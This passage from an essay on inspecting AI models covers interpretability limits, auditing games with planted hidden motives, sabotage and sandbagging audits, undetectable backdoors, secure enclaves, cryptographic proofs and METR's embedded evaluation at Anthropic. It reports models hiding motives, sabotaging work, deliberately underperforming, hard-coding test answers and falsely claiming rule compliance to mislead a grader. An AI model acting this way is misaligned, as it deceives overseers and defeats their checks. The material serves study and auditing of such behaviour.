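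Olah found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, easier to interpret than the less accurate AlexNet from 2012. Hubinger suspects that the final decline in interpretability comes from relying on human inspectors, and might disappear if AI systems helped them.

Two networks are weak evidence, and a larger comparison of image models goes against the idea. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked them which of two new images would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 answers about units in nine networks, no network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest seemed harder. But the study looked at one unit at a time, so it would have missed clear concepts spread over many units.

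There is even less evidence for language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tool for describing activations in words on two of Anthropic's small Haiku models and on the more capable Opus 4.6. The descriptions captured less of Opus 4.6's activations than of the Haiku models', yet those for Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the researchers knew to be there. The training differed between the three models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A better test would be to plant the same fault in models of five sizes and give inspectors equal time with each.

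### How much of a large model the tools cover

Even if a larger model's concepts are clearer, there are probably more of them to find. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. The researchers estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion words would take roughly a billion working features. The concepts an inspector cares about most may be far rarer than London boroughs.

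Many of the features also did nothing. About 2% never became active in the smallest autoencoder and 65% in the largest, so the largest had 34 times as many features but only about 12 times as many working ones. OpenAI largely solved this problem in a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, in which only 7% of features were inactive. But *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which describes that autoencoder, also found that larger models need more features for the same reconstruction error. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing, so the features were missing much of what GPT-4 had learned from the other nine-tenths.

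Descriptions in words don't depend on a fixed list of features, but they are slow to produce. Training the tool for Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 processors. At $3 per processor-hour, those 576 hours would cost about $1,700, which any serious inspector could afford. Running the tool is the bigger problem, because it writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it describes. Describing one activation for each token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover much longer transcripts. An AI agent can produce a transcript that long in a single task, so inspectors have to choose which moments to look at.

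A decoder that describes a model's activations may not need to be as large as that model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a decoder with four billion weights described larger models' activations better than decoders built from those models. If this also works for the most capable models, the cost of inspection need not rise as fast as the cost of the models.

Inspectors can therefore use these tools on very large models, and Anthropic already does. Nobody has shown that the share of a model the tools can explain stays constant as models grow, and the autoencoder results suggest that it shrinks unless the tools grow too.

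### A hidden motive and four teams

Hubinger's post also describes the auditing game, a way to measure whether inspection works. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle, and another has to work out what changed. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, reports the results of such a game with a language model.

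The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, the study found that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, but one was a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to satisfy 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. It also began to satisfy preferences it hadn't been trained to satisfy, which suggested that it had acquired a general motive to please reward models.

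Four teams had three days to find that motive. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send messages to the model, and failed.

This is weaker evidence for looking inside than it seems, because the only team without the weights also lacked the training data, which may have mattered more. Anthropic later explained that its interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour to the incriminating documents. An accidental fault may have no such documents behind it.

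Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had AI agents investigate a model with the same hidden motive, this time without access to its training data. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the motive between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions for that reply, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models.

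This is the best evidence so far that looking inside can reveal a motive that conversation does not. But the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool also had to read the right layer of the network. A version trained on a later layer detected individual habits but never the motive behind them. The researchers had revised the grading to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought earlier grading undervalued it. Agents that could search the early training text did well without the descriptions, which were "almost a distraction".

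### Agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can restart an AI agent as often as they like, so agents make it possible to compare tools and may eventually do much of the inspecting.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's game to an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the motive in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early idea, so the researchers ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They had used the same game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

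Repeating a search helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of success, 17 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, but the inspector would then have 17 reports, most of them wrong.

A similar problem arose in an Anthropic test that didn't inspect the models' internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was hard to find among thousands of conversations. A human auditor who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models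 correctly within two hours.

Reading transcripts was enough because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One even mentioned its "hidden goal" in its reasoning text. Black-box testing did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where some of the models deliberately underperformed by imitating a weaker model. Detectors that read activations were more promising, though not reliable. Training on a single correct example was the method that consistently revealed the models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well.

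### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A result from one planted motive may not apply to another. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it and half from example conversations. The researchers then used a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the models from confessing.

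An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could also talk to the model normally in every investigation, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many passages for the model to continue as plain text | no | 58.0% |
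| A second AI model sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | no | 53.2% |
| A second AI model writes many openings that the model's replies must start with | no | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards "honesty" | yes | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with conversation alone.

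One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On an easy model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in only one of 16 attempts by conversation, eight with sparse autoencoder features, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with a black-box method that forced many different openings. Looking inside therefore found something that ordinary conversation usually missed, but the better black-box method found it about as often. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped to reveal this. The agent and model revealed it when the agent had the model write the user's messages and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

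The agent may be partly to blame. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent, or a person, might have followed up the clue. Steering towards honesty did harm because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

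Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that are fairly easy to read. Faults that develop gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find by looking inside the model.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with behaviours that models had picked up on their own. In one example, a user asked the model Gemma to explain a script containing a function that generates random numbers. The function took two inputs named "max" and "min", and for the values 10 and 2 it returned numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 replies. When an AI agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one reply of 30, so the original names had misled the model.

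The agent found thousands of explanations like this by editing prompts and rerunning the model, typically for one or two dollars each. The researchers then tested whether looking inside the model would have helped predict the results. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult an activation oracle, written descriptions of activations, or sparse autoencoder features.

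None of the three tools improved the predictor's predictions. The researchers got the same result with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor already had both from the transcript. When an edit did change the behaviour, the verbal descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

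The test left out tools that change activations, which inspectors also use, because a predictor could have used them to run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Most of the behaviours tested were also simpler than deception, and a model might represent deception more distinctly. Still, if the tested tools can't explain why a model misread two variable names, inspectors should be cautious about trusting them to explain deception.

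Other results on activation oracles are mixed. *Activation Oracles*, which introduced the method, used it to extract secrets from models trained to keep them. The oracles beat every other method in two of three tests, and every other white-box method in all three. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that an oracle can often succeed by paraphrasing the text around an activation. On three tasks where paraphrasing couldn't help, oracles did no better than chance, or barely better. When researchers asked an oracle to predict the answer to a sum before the model had written it, the oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the sum was.

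An oracle finding nothing is also poor evidence that nothing is there, because an oracle tends to miss any obsession already present in the model it was built from. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, in *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*, found a similar failure when oracles read models trained to give hints about a secret word. Oracles built from the ordinary model recovered 38.8% of the words, while oracles built from the hint-giving models recovered only 21.6% of those models' own words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* confirms that the word is still in the activations, since an oracle built from a clean model can often extract it.

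### Inspection in the 2026 system cards

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic uses internal inspection mostly to explain behaviour that other tests have already revealed.

Automated tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that it sometimes ignored the results of its tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked it to solve a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had already worked out 491 before using the tool, and circuit tracing supported this. A tester could also have checked this by setting a sum that the model couldn't do without the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception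 only when the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to mislead the user.

In one case from the Claude Mythos Preview card, the model had instructions not to use macros, which are small stored routines. It used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming that it hadn't. The descriptions showed reasoning about how to mislead whoever graded the work, which did not appear in the reasoning text. Someone reading the program could have spotted the false claim but couldn't have told whether the model had a grader in mind. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card, interpretability methods regularly revealed signs of rule-breaking and concealment during such actions when the model's written reasoning contained none.

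Inspecting a model's activations is more useful than reading its text when the model may have recognised a test without saying so. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations showed signs that it recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. But in a test of whether it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, reading its text revealed more awareness of the test than inspecting its activations did. The researchers sampled only 50 points in replies of several thousand tokens, and usually missed the passage where the model mentioned the test.

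In their blog post about the August results, Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the inspection added. They also question the cards' claims about what a model believed. One card stated that a model had viewed bypassing a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the bypass was illegitimate, and a description of its activations doesn't establish that. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone changes the prompt or the activations and observes what happens.

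Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested met that standard. The researchers reported test results both with and without that awareness suppressed, so anyone can see what looking inside added.

### What no tool can guarantee

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study how hard it is to find circuits. An inspector might want the smallest circuit that can produce a certain output on its own. A network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, far too many to try, and under standard assumptions no method can always find the smallest circuit in a practical amount of time. Many versions of the problem remain hard even if the inspector accepts an approximate answer.

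This result, like Barceló and colleagues' results on explaining single decisions, concerns the worst case. Researchers do find useful circuits in real networks, and Adolfi and co-authors identify some less demanding questions that a computer can answer quickly. In practice, an inspector who has found one small circuit usually can't be sure that it is the smallest, or that no other part of the network does the same job.

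The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved a stronger limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a flaw that someone plants deliberately to control the model's output later. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody could find in a practical amount of time by testing the model's outputs. For certain simple kinds of network, even an inspector with all the weights and the training data couldn't find it in a practical amount of time.

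Ordinary inspection can still be useful, because this proof applies to flaws that a skilled adversary has designed to be undetectable. Nobody is hiding an unintended proxy for race in a bank's model, or Opus 4.6's habit of replying in Russian. The result about weights covers particular simple networks, not today's language models, though nobody has proved that language models are immune. The result does rule out a scanner that could certify any model from any source as free of backdoors. An inspector who doesn't trust the trainer would need evidence of how the model was trained, as well as the finished weights.

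She may sometimes be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and other co-authors, shows that this is possible when the pattern the model is supposed to learn is simple enough, such as one close to a weighted sum of the inputs. In such cases a bank could often have used a readable model instead.

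## Can outsiders inspect a model without exposing its secrets?

An inspector can read a company's weights or training records only if the company lets her, and most companies worry about what she might take away. She also needs to keep her test questions secret because, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne pointed out, a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. Engineers have tried to protect both sides' secrets with locked hardware and mathematical proofs. Some AI companies have also begun to give outside evaluators a desk and a laptop, with limits on what they may publish.

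### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss faults and may misread the ones they find. An auditor with the weights can attack the model's safeguards more effectively, study its parts separately, and train a copy a little further to see which abilities emerge.

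Many of these methods use gradients, which measure how quickly an output changes as each input changes. Take applicant B and the mortgage network with two units. Both units are active for B, so her score changes with her address answer at a rate of

−1.1 × 1.3 − 1.5 × 0.6 = −2.33

The same sum for her savings answer gives +2.92. Her old address therefore lowers her score, and more savings would raise it. These rates hold only near B's actual answers. Changing her address answer from yes to no raises the score by 1.96 rather than 2.33, because both units reach zero along the way.

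An auditor without the weights could learn much the same by submitting two more test applications. But if a network has a million inputs, changing them one at a time takes a million runs. An auditor with the weights could estimate the effect of changing each input from a single gradient calculation, which takes about as much computation as a few runs.

Casper and co-authors also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. None of this requires the developer to hand over a copy of the model, since auditors can work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises.

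*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Jacob Charnock and co-authors, January 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for access. It covers access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator has, and defines three levels. The last column of the table applies these levels to the bank.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the bank's auditor might get |
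|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box | minimal | decisions on test applications |
| AL2 | grey-box | substantial | scores as well as decisions, and a description of the training data |
| AL3 | white-box | comprehensive | weights, activations and training records |

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and co-authors published the same month, grades how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest of its four assurance levels is close to present practice, in which outsiders test a system for a limited time and take some of the company's statements on trust. Auditors at higher levels see more and rely less on the company's word. The highest level requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and it might be strong enough to support an international treaty.

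### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that either evaluators had to risk sending their questions to the company, or the company had to risk sending its weights to the evaluators. In August 2026 Google announced a test in which neither side had to show the other its secrets.

The test used a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs agreed code on encrypted data without revealing the data to the machine's owner. Such a test works roughly like this:

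1. Each side submits its code, and the other side approves it.
2. The enclave loads the code and computes its fingerprint, a long number that would come out differently if anyone had altered a single character.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer built in. This step, called attestation, lets both sides check from a distance that the enclave is running the code they approved.
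4. The developer sends the enclave the key to its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the key to her encrypted questions.
5. The enclave runs the model on the questions and releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, the software used to submit, approve and run each side's code. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had rehearsed the method in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had anything to hide.

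AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage founded, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

Restricting what leaves the enclave strongly protects the weights. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries about ten bits of information, while a model with a billion 16-bit weights contains 16 billion bits, so an evaluator who receives only the score can't reconstruct the model from it.

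A model can run in an enclave with little slowdown. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 and similar chips, Jianwei Zhu and co-authors found that protected mode added less than 7% to the time for most typical language-model queries, mainly because moving data on and off the chip took extra work. Staff time is probably a larger burden, since the pilot needed Google's security, legal and engineering teams to work with unfamiliar software.

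Google says it already protected outside testers' prompts with contracts and a policy of not logging them. The enclave added technical protection, but the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. They could not inspect all the code, and attestation shows only that a program is the one they approved, not that it is harmless. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google remained part of the chain that verified it. The arrangement therefore protects evaluators well against an employee curious about their questions, but less well against a company determined to cheat.

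Neither Google nor OpenMined published a score when announcing the pilot. The public learned that the method could work on a commercial model, but not whether that model was safe.

The pilot protected a test of Gemini's outputs, not an inspection of its internals. An enclave could also run programs that read activations. An evaluator could, for example, measure how strongly a model represents that it is being tested and release only the average. This would suit an inspector who already knew what to measure. But when Anthropic's researchers investigated why Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, they followed one clue to another and ended up reading the training examples. In an enclave, the developer might have to approve another program for every new step, and the evidence might be something it had never agreed to release.

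### Proving which model gave an answer

Even a perfect enclave test leaves open whether customers get the model that the evaluators tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggested giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier. A cryptographic commitment is a stricter form of the same idea. The developer computes and publishes

c = Commit(W, r)

where W stands for all the model's weights and r is a random number that stops outsiders from guessing W and checking the guess. Nobody can work out the weights from c, and the developer can't later find different weights that match it.

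Suppose the model then receives input x and gives answer y. The developer can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone who checks it that the developer knows some W and r for which

c = Commit(W, r) and y = f(x; W)

Here f is the published procedure for running the model. The proof reveals nothing else about W. If a language model generates its words partly at random, x must include the random numbers it used.

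It is possible to prove something about a number without revealing it, and a simpler case shows how this can work. Ann wants to convince her colour-blind friend Ben that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ann whether he did. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. When she succeeds, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

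If the bank had committed to its mortgage network, it could prove to applicant B that it had used the same weights to reject her as to approve A. This would rule out a loan officer having quietly used a harsher model for B. But she couldn't learn from the proof that those weights penalise her old address. The proof would also be valid if the bank had the wrong address on file, because it doesn't check whether the input x is correct.

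These proofs require a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved a full run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proving a billion answers a day would require more than ten million processors running around the clock. Anthropic published FlashProve, its own work on such proofs, in 2026.

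A developer doesn't need to prove every answer, though. Suppose it secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, and an auditor demands proofs for 300 past answers picked at random. The chance that at least one of them came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This works only if the developer recorded its answers before learning which ones she would pick.

A proof that y = f(x; W) reveals almost nothing else about the model. The weights could contain a backdoor, produce dangerous advice or come from stolen data, and the proof would still be correct. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends such proofs to audits. A developer commits to its training data as well as its weights, then computes whatever function an auditor asks for and proves that the result is right.

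An auditor could ask the bank to prove that changing the address answer never changes the decision, whatever the payment and savings answers are. The bank couldn't, because the claim is false for people like B, whose payments are affordable and whose savings are small. If the bank refused without a good explanation, the auditor would have reason to look further. But someone first has to think of asking about addresses. The enclave has the same limitation, which is a good reason to let people explore the model.

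### Inspectors inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. But both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

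The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Watching them might prevent leaks, but it could also make staff less willing to tell an evaluator about a problem. Another person with experience of such dealings said that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

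Two days after that report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

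Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Under the reported terms, Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

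METR also has to protect what it learns. It sorts confidential information into six levels, and researchers discuss the most sensitive unreleased models only by codename (METR, 2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive, but it calls both incidents near-misses.

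### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's first large assessment under this kind of access looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

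Anthropic offered METR measurements from several stages of training, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't request or receive access to try the unreleased models. Its assessment therefore drew on records and people, and it depended on Anthropic to supply accurate records.

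Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. The redacted evidence includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving and details of what might slow its research down.

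Readers can still examine the part based on benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, scores on Anthropic's combined index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Readers can't tell from these numbers alone whether progress barely sped up or nearly tripled in pace, and METR narrowed the range partly with evidence that nobody else can check.

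METR stated that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so METR may have been working under older terms. If the October terms did apply, the categories are broader than they sound.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also withdrew midway from one part of the inspection, in which METR planned to check how the company divides its computing between safety research and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. The public knows about the withdrawal only because METR disclosed it.

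Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can reasonably treat the published evidence as the main basis for those conclusions.

### Two versions of one risk report

METR also read a public and a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The comparison shows what an inspector inside a company can contribute even when she can't publish what she saw.

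In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

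The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but sounded more certain than Anthropic was, on a question with practical consequences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have discovered the difference in wording from the public report alone.

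METR had found a different problem in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR (2026) writes that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had published only a verdict of "low risk", readers would not have learned that the report's evidence was inadequate or why METR accepted the conclusion anyway.

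### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

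Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has yearly revenue of about $70 billion and could survive losing this contract, but it uses Anthropic's products on a large scale, so its managers have a reason not to upset Anthropic. Stanciuc also notes that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

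METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it did use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. It has other sources of funding, and in August 2026 its *Updates* announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

Evaluators can depend on a company for more than money. METR acknowledged that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. The risk of losing access may be the harder problem, because an evaluator without access to the leading developers has little to evaluate.

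Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and has no powers that Anthropic can't take away. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the work.

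Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. METR has similar daily access but, as Gyges rightly says, not the same authority. A bank can't send an examiner home because it dislikes her questions, or decide which of her findings the regulator may read. METR has still been of some use without that authority, because it published an unwelcome comparison between Anthropic's public and private statements.

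### Can a trusted verdict replace public evidence?

How much a verdict should change a reader's mind depends on how independent the evaluator is. Suppose a reader thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A competent and honest evaluator would call 95% of safe models safe, but also 10% of unsafe ones. If she calls this one safe, the reader should raise his estimate from 50% to about 90%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that she would have called it safe whatever she found, because she wanted to keep her access. The same verdict should then raise his estimate only to about 72%:

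(0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3) / [(0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3)] ≈ 0.72

A second evaluator with the same worry about access would add less than her expertise suggests.

METR's conclusion about Anthropic's research speed went further than the company's own public statement, which is some evidence that METR wasn't just telling Anthropic what it wanted to hear. That evidence isn't decisive, because Amodei had already been arguing that AI was speeding up AI research and that the industry should slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

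An inspector's verdict can replace public evidence when any competent inspector would interpret that evidence the same way. If an auditor reports that the bank's tree contains a question about old addresses, the public doesn't need to see the tree to believe her. The evidence at Anthropic was much less clear. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might reasonably reach a different conclusion, but they can't see the redacted evidence.

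Someone with the legal power to obtain the full report could provide a second review. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and he supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full version. This resembles Lazar's idea that elected representatives should inspect what the public can't see. The representatives would need their own experts, but voters would no longer have to rely on a group that Anthropic chose to let in.

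Anthropic could also publish the missing evidence after a delay. Details of training methods lose much of their commercial value once rivals have made the same improvements, so the company might have little left to protect within a year or two. Researchers could then check how well METR had judged the evidence. That would help people decide whether to trust its next verdict, but it would come too late for decisions about the models METR assessed in 2026.

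## What has inspection, or its refusal, changed in practice?

Long before any AI company brought in outside evaluators, courts had to decide what happens when a company refuses to show how its system works. Two American courts ruled on cases involving secret scores within a year of each other, without seeing how the scores worked. One upheld a prison sentence, and the other let a group of teachers continue their lawsuit.

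### A prison sentence and a teaching job

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's file included a report from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

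In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Defendants have a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he argued that he could not check a score whose maker, Northpointe, kept the weighting of its factors secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand. The report containing the score listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and Loomis could have corrected any wrong answers. He and the judge had the same report, and the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

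But those 21 answers were only inputs. Applicant B could likewise confirm that she once lived in a listed postcode without finding out that the bank counts it against her. The judge had the same report, but this didn't help Loomis much because the judge couldn't check the score either. An expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

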